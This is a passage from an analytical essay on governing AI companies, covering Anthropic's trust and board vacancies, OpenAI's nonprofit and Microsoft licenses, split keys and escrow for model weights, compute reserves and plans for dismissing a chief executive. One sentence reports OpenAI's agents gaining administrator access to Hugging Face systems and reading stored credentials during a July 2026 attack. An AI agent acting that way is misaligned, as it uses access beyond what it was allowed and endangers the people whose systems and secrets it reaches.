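The trustees have less security than directors on a staggered board. They serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and a majority of trustees makes each appointment. Investors have no vote, so they can't take advantage of the short terms, but other trustees can. If three of the five came to favor management, they could let the terms of the other two run out within a year and choose more agreeable replacements, without accusing anyone of misconduct.

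Five-year terms, with one ending each year, would make this much slower. The three would still win votes, but the two dissenters could stay for years, see the same information and put their objections on record. Longer terms would make it harder to get rid of a lazy or incompetent trustee, so the trust would also need a way to remove members for cause.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that its board, which included founders, had chosen the first five trustees after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Of the five, only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is still a trustee, so the founders' ties to the trust are no longer mainly with people they helped pick. But the first trustees chose their successors, directly or indirectly, and a group that chooses its own members tends to choose people it finds congenial.

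Founders still have some chance to influence appointments. Zinner reports that the trustees must give advance notice of a new trustee to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to oversee nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The notice gives a founder time to object privately before the trustees have committed themselves, but not the power to veto their choice.

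Trustees can also leave for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for an executive post has a reason not to annoy the executives. A rule against joining the company for two years after leaving the trust would remove that reason.

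Cuéllar's departure left the trust with three trustees and two empty places until Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. If the trust needs just a majority of its serving members to act, two people could have chosen most of Anthropic's board during that time. The fifth place was still empty when the company prepared its final prospectus, the document describing its shares to investors. Four trustees can split evenly, and then a single resignation or missed renewal decides which side wins. The trust could reduce this risk by keeping a list of candidates who have already agreed to serve.

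### One empty seat and a tied board

A vacancy among the directors can be more serious, because the trust can lose its majority immediately. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats, which have no vote.

Directors appointed by the trust first held a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, after the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, according to a company announcement that Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes. In May one of them, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, resigned. His seat was still empty in early October, when loops described the board. The board then had three trust appointees, Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, and three other directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela; and Yasmin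 Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tie.

Suppose management had asked this board to approve a model's release and the trust's three directors had opposed it. A full board would have rejected the release by four votes to three. With one seat empty, the vote would have been three to three. A tied motion normally fails, but Dario Amodei could have cast an extra vote to approve the release, so one resignation could have reversed the result.

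The tie-break did not apply where the chief executive had a conflict of interest, so he presumably could not have used it in a vote on his own dismissal. He would not have needed it, because a tie would have left him in office.

No such split is known to have happened, and the trust could have ended the risk by appointing a fourth director, though it had not done so after about five months. Careful recruitment takes time, especially since Kreps seems to have left over a conflict of interest that a replacement must avoid. But because of the delay, the trust had an actual majority for only a few weeks of the first six months in which it could fill four seats.

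It is unclear whether the tie-break remained in force after the listing. If it did, the chief executive may be able to decide a split vote whenever there is a vacancy among the trust's directors. Otherwise, a tie can still stop the trust's directors from making the company act, for example by withdrawing a model already on sale.

A charter can solve both problems. Delaware law allows a charter to give some directors more than one vote, which is how a chief executive can have a tie-break. Anthropic could use the same power to let the trust's remaining directors cast the vote of an empty trust seat until the trust fills it. The trust would then have no reason to rush an appointment. To stop the trust from leaving the seat empty for convenience, the extra vote could expire after six months.

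### At OpenAI, the nonprofit's own seats matter

Staggering OpenAI Group's board would weaken the OpenAI Foundation, which can currently replace the Group's directors at any time. If the Group had nine directors with staggered terms, removable only for cause, the Foundation would need two annual elections to replace a majority. Directors who had sided with management in a dispute over safety could remain in control for more than a year. Staggered terms protect whoever holds the seats, so they help a mission-guarding board when they apply to its own members, not to the directors it oversees.

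The Foundation has no stockholders who could remove its directors, so apart from a court or a state attorney general, the main threat to a director's seat is the other directors. Secure terms would therefore mostly help a director in the minority, such as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, if the rest of the board wanted a less demanding safety committee. They might also have helped Helen Toner in 2023, when by her account Altman tried to get her off the board over a paper she had co-written. If directors could be removed only for cause, he would have had to persuade the others that the paper amounted to serious misconduct.

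The same rule would protect Altman, who is also a director of the Foundation. A board that dismissed him as chief executive might have to keep him as a director for years, with access to its papers and discussions. The simplest solution is to end any executive's board term automatically when they lose their job. The protection would then cover only directors who don't work for the company.

Secure terms don't address the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. When the Foundation decides whether to overrule the Group or replace its directors, most of the people voting sit on both boards, so they are judging decisions they helped make and might have to remove themselves from the Group's board. The usual tests of a director's independence don't catch this conflict because they mainly cover employment, payments and family ties.

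Overlap between the two boards gives the Foundation's directors current knowledge of the business and prevents the boards from working at cross purposes. Directors who sit on both boards also have a legal right to inspect the Group's records, which Kolter and Christiano lack. The Foundation could keep these advantages with two or three shared directors. On a nine-seat board, that would leave six or seven directors who do not sit on the Group's board. Those directors should choose their own successors. If the shared directors helped to choose them, the overlap could formally end while the same people kept control.

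### Protected directors can be wrong

Directors who can't lose an election keep their seats even when they are wrong. If Anthropic's trustees elected directors who blocked a safe and useful model out of excessive caution, the public stockholders and the people who would have benefited from the model could do little about it. A protected board's mistakes mainly harm others, and a body that picks its own members may never hear from anyone who would point those mistakes out.

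The record of takeover defenses gives some support to this worry. In the cases Bebchuk and his colleagues studied, stockholders of companies that stayed independent were worse off on average than if the company had accepted the bid. Airgas's directors, however, were right to hold out, since the company sold for $143 a share five years after Air Products abandoned its offer of $70. Decisions about safety are also harder to judge than decisions about price. People could later compare Airgas's sale price with Air Products's offer, but nobody may ever learn whether a model that a board held back would have caused a disaster.

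A mission-guarding board exists partly to refuse things that stockholders want, so having stockholders elect it would be a poor remedy. Instead, an attorney general or a court could have the power to remove members for serious neglect, and the board could be required to publish the reasons for its main decisions, leaving out confidential details. Members could also serve one long, nonrenewable term, as the director of the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office does. A trustee with a single six-year term would not need to please colleagues to keep her place, and the public would know when she had to leave. Under Anthropic's one-year renewable terms, a trustee must win her colleagues' approval every year and can stay for decades if she gets it.

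### Secure seats and pressure to resign

Protecting OpenAI's directors completely from removal would probably not have saved the board in November 2023, because they gave in to a threatened staff walkout, not a vote to remove them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* cites OpenAI as a warning against assuming that the real distribution of power in an AI company matches its legal documents.

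Voting rights don't always show who could apply such pressure. At Anthropic, Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's account, all of it in Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters and so can't help to vote out a director. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. But several of the holders also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that set out when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. The length of the directors' terms would offer no protection if a supplier used these contractual rights to put pressure on the company, though Zinner cautions that their existence does not show that any supplier has done so.

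A charter can't stop a director from resigning, but it can change what others gain when she does. OpenAI's directors were able to agree on their successors as part of a settlement, which gave their opponents a reason to press them to resign. Suppose that a court or a panel of outside institutions had to fill any seat that a director gave up within 90 days of dismissing the chief executive. The directors could not then have handed the company to a board that Altman accepted, so their opponents would have had less reason to demand that they quit. The employees could still have gone to Microsoft, though, and more of them might have done so if they had had to wait weeks for strangers to choose a new board.

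## Holding computing power, model weights and intellectual property outside management's reach

The employees who threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft in November 2023 could expect to keep working with the same technology there. On the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Nadella (2023) assured customers in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under a long-term agreement with OpenAI. He soon added, in remarks quoted by Windows Central, that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation, not just to serve the products". He was trying to calm customers and may have exaggerated, but the directors had no obvious way to keep OpenAI's technology from a team that left.

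OpenAI's board would have been in a stronger position if it had held something the team needed and could not get from Microsoft. This could have been intellectual property, model weights or computing power.

### What each asset would let a board do

Intellectual property includes copyright in code, patents on inventions, trademarks in names such as ChatGPT, and trade secrets, meaning valuable methods a company keeps confidential. The owner can refuse to license it or attach conditions. At an AI company, trade secrets probably matter most because they include the methods for training models. They are also the hardest to hold because employees know them.

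A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files. Anyone who has the files, the software to run them and enough chips can use the model without help from the people who trained it. A board that controlled the files could refuse to release them to a partner or a departing team. It would have to act before the files were copied, because nobody can reliably recall a copy.

Computing power can't be copied. A chip working on one job can't do another, and unused hours can't be saved for later. A board with its own supply could keep safety research going, or keep an existing model online, after staff had left, but it would still need the weights and some people to do the work.

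### A nonprofit that owns the technology and licenses it

The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. When the Foundation created the company in 2005, it kept the trademarks and other intellectual property and licensed them to the company, according to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*. It also kept control of the repository that holds Firefox's source code. The Foundation seems to earn money from the licenses too. ProPublica lists $23.9 million of its $37.2 million in 2024 revenue as coming from program services, which probably includes the company's license fees, since contributions and investment income account for nearly all the rest.

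Mozilla publishes Firefox's code under an open-source license, which lets anyone copy and change it, so in practice it can withhold only the trademarks. In 2006 Mozilla objected to how Debian, a free operating system, was distributing a modified browser under the Firefox name. Debian renamed the browser Iceweasel and kept distributing it for about ten years, so Mozilla protected its name but didn't stop Debian from using its technology.

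A mission-guarding board could expect much the same from a trademark. If the OpenAI Foundation owned the ChatGPT name, a departing team would have to win customers under another one. A name also keeps its value longer than a model does. But a trademark owner can lose the mark if it fails to supervise the quality of what its licensees sell. Supervision takes staff, and the Foundation began hiring only in March 2026.

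Owning the rest of the technology would take more work, because OpenAI Group's employees would have to assign their inventions to the Foundation as they made them. Otherwise the Foundation would soon own only obsolete methods. The Group's license could run for a year at a time, or end if the Group released a model that the SSC had halted. If the Group kept using the technology after the license ended, the Foundation could sue for infringement and ask for a temporary order to stop it, which a judge can grant within days if the case is clear.

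A lawsuit works less well against people who leave. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Departing employees may not take trade secrets, but it is hard to prove which parts of an engineer's knowledge are secret and which are ordinary skill. Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, had unusually good evidence when it sued Uber in 2017, because one of its former engineers had downloaded about 14,000 files, but the case still took a year to settle.

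Such a transfer is also harder once a company has investors and lenders. Mozilla adopted its structure when it founded its company, which has no outside stockholders. OpenAI Group's investors have paid for shares in a business that owns its technology, and they would resist a transfer that left it with only a license. Lenders who already have a registered claim on an asset can generally still seize it after the company gives it away. Creditors can also ask a court to reverse a gift made while the company was insolvent, which is a concern for a business with large losses.

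OpenAI began with a design close to this one and moved away from it. In his lawsuit, Elon Musk complained that the nonprofit had transferred its intellectual property and employees to a for-profit company in exchange for equity, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether the transfer was proper.

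Until 2025 OpenAI was also committed to the nonprofit owning artificial general intelligence (AGI) once it was developed. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned the attorneys general that the planned restructuring would end this commitment by default and argued that this would hand wealth and power to investors at the public's expense. The final California terms do not restore the commitment. They mention the intellectual property "of the NFP or the PBC as the case may be", so the Foundation may still own some, but they don't identify any.

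### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Even a nonprofit that owns everything is bound by the licenses it has already granted. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and supplied custom-built supercomputers. In return it received OpenAI's "know-how" and an exclusive license, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Nadella testified that he had insisted on these terms because Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" (GeekWire) and he wanted to be sure that it could use the results and keep building its own knowledge.

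In January 2025, Microsoft went from being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier to having a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to provide any new capacity. Two larger revisions to their agreement followed.

| | Terms from 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive license, leaving out AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights last through 2032 and cover models made after AGI | Non-exclusive license through 2032 |
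| Confidential research methods | Microsoft received "know-how" | Rights last until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | The announcement does not mention them |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | The announcement does not mention AGI |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft supplied it | OpenAI buys $250 billion more from Microsoft, which gives up its right of first refusal | OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider |

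The exclusion of AGI from OpenAI's intellectual property licenses with Microsoft was the closest any AI company's board has come to having the power to refuse a license. OpenAI's 2023 description of its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, let the nonprofit's board decide whether AGI had been reached. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw this as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

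The AGI clause gave the directors nothing they could use in November 2023. OpenAI described the clause as excluding only the AGI system from Microsoft's rights, so Microsoft would have kept its rights to GPT-4 whatever the board declared. The contract also seems to have set a very high threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. No court would have believed that GPT-4 could do this. Even with a stronger case, the directors could have made the declaration only once, and they would have been threatening the company that supplied their computing power.

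The October 2025 agreement largely removed this power. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights now included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", and that it kept its rights to model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Its research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would no longer depend on technological progress, which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The 2026 terms benefit OpenAI by letting it license the same technology to others. If Microsoft hired away much of the staff again, the Foundation could at least direct the Group to look for another partner.

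But Microsoft's license could also weaken a decision by the SSC. The committee can halt a release by OpenAI, but the published terms don't make clear whether Microsoft, a separate company, could offer the halted model itself. A clause that starts Microsoft's rights to a model only once the SSC has cleared it would settle this. Microsoft has accepted a similar condition before. The 2025 agreement limits the computing power it may use if it builds AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone has declared AGI. However, that limit was far above the size of any leading system at the time, so Microsoft gave up little by agreeing to it.

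### Consent before weights leave the company

A consent right leaves the weights with the company but lets the board veto their transfer. The Foundation's right to approve sales of OpenAI Group's material assets is one form of this. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) extends the right to any "Deemed Liquidation Event" but does not define the term. In standard venture capital documents, it covers mergers, and the sale or exclusive license of substantially all of a company's assets.

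The clause covers neither a non-exclusive license nor a copy of the weights on a partner's servers, so management could probably give a partner almost everything of practical value without needing the Foundation's approval under it. The SSC may have a better claim to be asked, because the safekeeping of weights is plainly a security matter. Anthropic's trust has a right to notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model, but loops describes no right to refuse.

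Not For Private Gain had asked for broader powers in May 2025. It called for a contract giving the nonprofit at least the powers it held over OpenAI's earlier for-profit company, with protection against later amendment. The nonprofit had full management control of that company, so these powers would presumably have covered licenses and copies as well as sales.

A clause covering model weights would require the board's consent before a usable copy left the company's control, whether by sale, license, publication or transfer to a partner. It would need an exception for the cloud providers that run the company's products, because otherwise the board would have to approve transfers every week. The clause belongs in the company's charter, so that a recipient can't plausibly claim they didn't know about it.

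Enforcement is the weak point. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could declare a transfer unlawful, award damages and order the recipient to delete the files. But nobody could be sure that every copy was gone, so a board needs a technical barrier as well as a legal one to make its veto effective.

### Splitting the key between board and management

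The company could encrypt its weights and divide the key, so that management alone could not unlock them. The standard method is one that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose that the key is a secret number *s*. A computer picks a random number *a*, gives management *s + a*, gives the board *s + 2a* and gives an outside custodian *s + 3a*. Any two of them can subtract one share from the other to find *a*, and then work out *s*. One share alone reveals nothing, because every possible *s* fits it equally well with some value of *a*. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes that last statement exactly true.)

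With these shares, the board and the custodian could unlock the weights after management walked out. Management and the custodian could also unlock them without the board, so the custodian's contract should forbid it to help management unless the board agrees or a court orders it to.

The researcher Andrew Trask proposed a more ambitious version in a 2017 tutorial on encrypted deep learning. His network stayed encrypted during training, and whoever held the key could unlock the whole network or only individual answers. Computing on encrypted numbers is still far too slow for the largest models. Some newer AI chips offer a practical compromise by decrypting weights only inside protected memory, after checking that approved software is running. A company could set such a system to require new authorization from both the board and management every 30 days.

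In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to its model weights required authorization from two people. Both work for the company, so the rule protects the weights from a thief or a rogue employee but not from management. No AI developer is publicly known to have given its board a share of the key to its model weights.

Engineers could get around a divided key in many ways. Training a model produces intermediate copies, and a team could keep one that was never encrypted. It could also train a new model on the old one's answers, which transfers some of the ability without copying the weights. The board's own staff would have to check regularly that the protected copies were the only complete ones. They should also keep the board's share of the key off the company's network. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's internal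 systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

The bigger problem is that a board may not dare to use its share. If OpenAI's Foundation refused to renew its authorization for every model at once, ChatGPT would stop working for everyone, including hospitals, businesses and governments that depend on it. The company would lose most of its income, and the Foundation's own stake would lose much of its value. Management would guess that the directors would not carry out such a threat.

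Separate keys for separate models and uses would make the threat easier to believe. The SSC could let existing products keep running and withhold authorization only for the unreleased model under dispute or for copies going to a new partner. The refusal would deny the company something it wanted but did not yet have, and the committee could sustain it for months.

### Escrow

A board that can't get a share of the working key might still arrange for a spare copy to be held in escrow, where a neutral agent keeps it and hands it over when a stated event occurs. Software customers have long used escrow for source code, so that they can maintain a program if its supplier goes bankrupt. US bankruptcy law generally lets such a customer keep its license, and its rights under a related escrow agreement, even if the bankrupt supplier tries to cancel them.

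In an AI version of this arrangement, the company would still own the weights, and the escrow agent would hold an encrypted copy for the board. The deposit would need to include the code for running the model and enough documentation for people unfamiliar with it to use it. The Foundation would also need a license that took effect when the agent released the deposit, because having the files wouldn't give it the right to use them.

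The idea of putting model weights in escrow is borrowed from software contracts, and no leading AI developer has announced an escrow that would release weights to its overseers. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, but it holds those copies itself.

Whether an escrow would be useful in a crisis depends on what triggers the release. Under an ordinary agreement, the customer gives notice and the supplier has perhaps ten days to object before the agent releases the deposit. If the supplier objects, the matter goes to arbitration. The dispute at OpenAI lasted five days. A faster agreement could name events that the escrow agent can check, such as a product being offline for 48 hours or a written statement from the company's payroll provider that more than a third of the staff have resigned. "A serious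 breach of the mission" would not work as a trigger, because the two sides would disagree about whether one had occurred.

A deposit also loses value as better models come out. GPT-4 was the leading model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By July 2024 OpenAI was selling GPT-4o mini, a small model that users preferred to GPT-4 in blind comparisons, for about a two-hundredth of GPT-4's original price per word of input. A board holding only the GPT-4 files would by then have had little to bargain with. The company would have to deposit each new model soon after training, and the agent would have to test that the files worked. Every deposit also gives thieves and foreign intelligence services another place to attack.

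An escrow also should not publish the weights if management misbehaves, because no board can limit the use of a dangerous model once anyone can download it. Publication would be a frightening threat, but management would know that a body with a duty to the public could hardly carry it out. The escrow should release the weights only to the Foundation, which could use the copy to keep services running, study the model, or license it to a company willing to accept the SSC's conditions.

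### The promise of computing power to the Superalignment team

Any of these uses would require chips, and OpenAI's best-known promise to set chips aside for safety failed. In July 2023 the company formed the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than humans. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

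*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never came close to receiving 20%. It drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which management reset every quarter. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

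One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only capacity secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total capacity tripled every year, roughly the pace it reported between 2023 and 2025, the team's share of the total would have shrunk quickly however the 20% was calculated.

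| Reading of the promise | Share of total capacity, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of it every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% of it for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have argued in the first year that it was keeping its promise.

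A clearer formula would have helped only if somebody could have enforced it. The promise was a public announcement, and the team had no contract it could take to court. It relied on Sutskever, the only member with enough standing inside the company to argue for its share. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, in which Sutskever had taken part, though another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. So the team most concerned with long-term safety may have lost resources because its leader had sided with the board. A reserve of computing power would not help a board in a dispute with executives who could cut it.

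### Computing power under a contract the board signs

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on big technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Management would still control the computing power under such a rule, so a board would be safer if it were the cloud provider's customer itself.

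The Foundation would sign a contract with a provider for a fixed number of chip-hours a month, which would rise whenever the Group's own capacity grew. The Group would pay a year in advance, and only the Foundation's officers could open or close accounts. The contract would take effect without an emergency to trigger it. The SSC's reviewers and outside safety researchers would use the chips every day, so that the capacity wasn't wasted and someone would notice at once if it disappeared. If the provider cut off access, the Foundation could sue in its own name.

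No AI developer is known to have made such a contract for its overseers. OpenAI's closest equivalent is the Support and Services Agreement, but the Delaware News (2025) summary does not list computing power among the things the Group must provide. The California version refers more broadly to "resources", which could include it. Even then, the Group's employees would run the machines and could see what the Foundation was doing with them.

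The Foundation could afford a computing contract of its own. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A contract 1% that size would cost $2.5 billion, a little over 1% of the Foundation's stake at the March 2026 valuation. Finding a willing supplier may be harder. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to take scarce capacity away from its own AI teams. A supplier in that position would rather serve the company than reserve chips for a board that might one day oppose it, especially if the supplier owned shares in the company. Splitting the contract between two providers would reduce the risk that one of them could cut off all the board's computing power.

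The reserve would be large enough to test models and keep a service running on a small scale, but not to train a competitor to the company's next model. The board would also need engineers to run it. In November 2023 only 23 OpenAI employees reportedly did not sign the staff letter. If the right engineers had been among them, and the board had held the weights and its own chips, they might have kept GPT-4 online for some customers, but they could not have carried on OpenAI's research.

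## Planning a chief executive's removal and succession

Even a board with its own chips and a copy of the model weights needs someone to run the company as soon as it dismisses the chief executive. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, they chose Mira Murati to replace him without making sure that she would serve against his wishes, and within two days she was working to bring him back.

### Why a loyal deputy may refuse to take over

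When a chief executive retires, the board usually has years to compare candidates, and the departing executive helps to train them. When one dies or falls ill, a deputy takes over within hours and the board searches for a successor later. A sudden resignation works in much the same way. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on November 12, 2026, after 33 years, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the board began a search inside and outside the company.

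In all these cases everyone agrees that the job is vacant, but a dismissed chief executive may want it back, and he can still call employees, investors and reporters. His deputy, whom he probably promoted, would fill in out of loyalty if he were ill, but the same loyalty may lead her to refuse if the board has dismissed him. In *Coworker Complementarity and the Stability of Top Management Teams* (2006), Rachel Hayes, Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer found that other top executives were more likely to leave a company around the time its chief executive did.

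At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the obvious stand-in for the chief executive has close ties to him, which could be a problem if the board removed him. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The Verge, reported that Greg Brockman was running OpenAI's day-to-day operations by August 2026. Other senior deputies, including Fidji Simo and Brad Lightcap, had left. Brockman would be a natural choice if Altman fell ill, but in 2023 he quit on the day the board dismissed Altman.

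### A removal plan, step by step

A plan starts with the grounds for dismissal. A Delaware board can usually dismiss a chief executive without giving a reason, but employees and investors will want one. The board can list in advance the conduct it would treat as disqualifying, such as misreporting safety tests to directors or releasing a model the SSC had halted. For each item, the plan should specify what evidence the board would need and how much of it the board could publish without exposing an informant.

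The directors then have to vote in a way that a court will uphold. If they call a special meeting, they must notify every director, including a chief executive who sits on the board. They generally don't have to announce the agenda of a regular meeting. An ordinary Delaware board can also act in writing without meeting, but only if every director consents, so a chief executive on the board can block it. Delaware lets a nonprofit's charter set different rules, and at OpenAI's nonprofit four of the six directors signed the document that dismissed Altman.

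The directors may plan a dismissal in private, but they risk a lawsuit if they lie about it. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014), the other directors of a software company had removed its founder as chief executive at a regular meeting. He sued, complaining that they had given him no warning and had lied about why the company's lawyer was present. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they did not owe him advance notice. It said a court could reverse a decision obtained by deception, but found that the founder had waited too long to challenge his removal and had gone along with it.

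Next, the board needs an emergency successor who has agreed to step in during a dispute, not only an illness. The directors should ask her in private whether she would take the job even if the chief executive and most of his team objected, and whether she would publicly support the decision. They should also tell her what she would have to defend. If she declines, they can look for someone else before they act.

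Even a sincere promise may be broken after a weekend of calls from angry colleagues, so the board should have a second candidate from outside management, possibly one of its own members. Commentary to the New York Stock Exchange's rules (NYSE 2003) makes this easier by letting a director who has served as interim chief executive count as independent again afterwards. Nasdaq has a similar rule for interim jobs that last no more than a year. A director already knows the company and owes nothing to the person she replaces, though she may know too little about AI research to reassure the company's researchers.

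The successor also needs control of the company's operations. Banks usually require a certificate from the corporate secretary, often an employee who reports to management, before they accept a new signatory. The board can file a list of substitutes with the bank in advance. It should also name the people who would suspend the dismissed executive's access to model weights and give the successor control of payroll, email and the company's public accounts. At OpenAI, the successor would also inherit a safety decision, because under the company's Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a designated alternate makes the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker notes.

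Severance terms are easiest to agree on at hiring, when neither side is angry. The contract can set what the company will pay and make payment depend on the executive handing over his work and giving up any board seat. Negotiating late can be expensive, as it was at WeWork, an office rental company. Its founder, Adam Neumann, stepped down as chief executive in September 2019 after a planned stock offering collapsed. The next month, as part of a deal to rescue the company, the investor SoftBank offered him a package worth up to about $1.7 billion, much of it for his shares.

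A severance payment would have much less effect on someone like Dario Amodei. Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. Each stake would be worth roughly $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the stock offering. His shares might restrain him a little, since a public fight would reduce their value.

Last, the plan should set dates for starting the search for a permanent chief executive and for choosing one. If the interim period has no end date, the interim leader has less authority and the dismissed executive has more time to campaign for his return.

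### November 2023 with a plan

OpenAI's directors took some of these steps and skipped others. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel when Ilya Sutskever told him on a video call that he had been fired, according to 中国企业家杂志's retelling of an account in a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

| Step | What the board did | Probable effect of doing it better |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds and evidence | Accused Altman of a lack of candor without giving examples | Moderate: Emmett Shear and Microsoft would have had reasons to consider |
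| Vote and notice | Four of six directors signed; Altman learned on the call | None: the board did not lose in court |
| Emergency successor | Named Murati, who was unwilling to defend the decision | Large: Altman would have lost his most important ally in management |
| Second candidate | Looked for one over the weekend and hired Shear on Sunday | Moderate: someone could have taken over as soon as Murati wavered |
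| Bank accounts and systems | No reported loss of control | Little |
| Severance | Altman had no equity in OpenAI to bargain over | Little |
| Date for the search | Announced a search without a deadline | Little on its own |

A committed successor would have had the best chance of changing the result, because Microsoft was still publicly backing Murati on Friday. If she had spent the weekend explaining the decision to employees and asking Microsoft for patience, Nadella might have waited before offering everyone a job. The staff would also have had an alternative to Altman's immediate return or the end of OpenAI.

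The directors struggled to find a second candidate at short notice. The Information reported that weekend that they had approached Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and that both had declined. Shear accepted, but he had to learn about the company and the dispute at the same time, and he threatened to resign over the absence of evidence. A candidate who had read the evidence in October would at least not have had that objection.

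But Murati may have turned against the decision because she saw that the staff had. A more determined successor would have faced the same pending share sale and the same researchers loyal to Altman. She might have held out for another week or won the board better terms, but she would have been less likely to keep Altman out for good unless Microsoft had also refused to hire the people who left.

### What the stock exchanges require

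The NYSE requires listed companies to adopt and publish governance guidelines that cover management succession. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart quotes the rule, which calls for policies on choosing and reviewing the chief executive and on succession "in the event of an emergency or the retirement of the CEO". The rule does not mention dismissal, so a company can comply and still have no plan for a dispute like OpenAI's.

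Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, has no equivalent rule. The law firm Weil's guide *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) calls the NYSE's and Nasdaq's governance standards very similar but not identical, and succession is one of the differences. The company directors' association NACD (2019) explains that governance guidelines are compulsory on the NYSE and voluntary on exchanges such as Nasdaq.

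Nasdaq did not require companies to plan for succession, so Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" did not exempt it from any such duty. That status would not have exempted it on the NYSE either, because the 2003 rules excuse controlled companies from having a majority of independent directors and independent nominating and pay committees, but not from publishing guidelines. The current manual, NYSE (2026), still has an exemption for controlled companies.

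At many companies, the nominating and governance committee oversees succession planning. Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. If the committee has this job at Anthropic, she would help plan for her brother's replacement and perhaps for her own promotion. Anthropic could instead give the task to its lead independent director, Reed Hastings, and the other directors elected by the LTBT. Nasdaq already requires independent directors to meet regularly without management, even at controlled companies.

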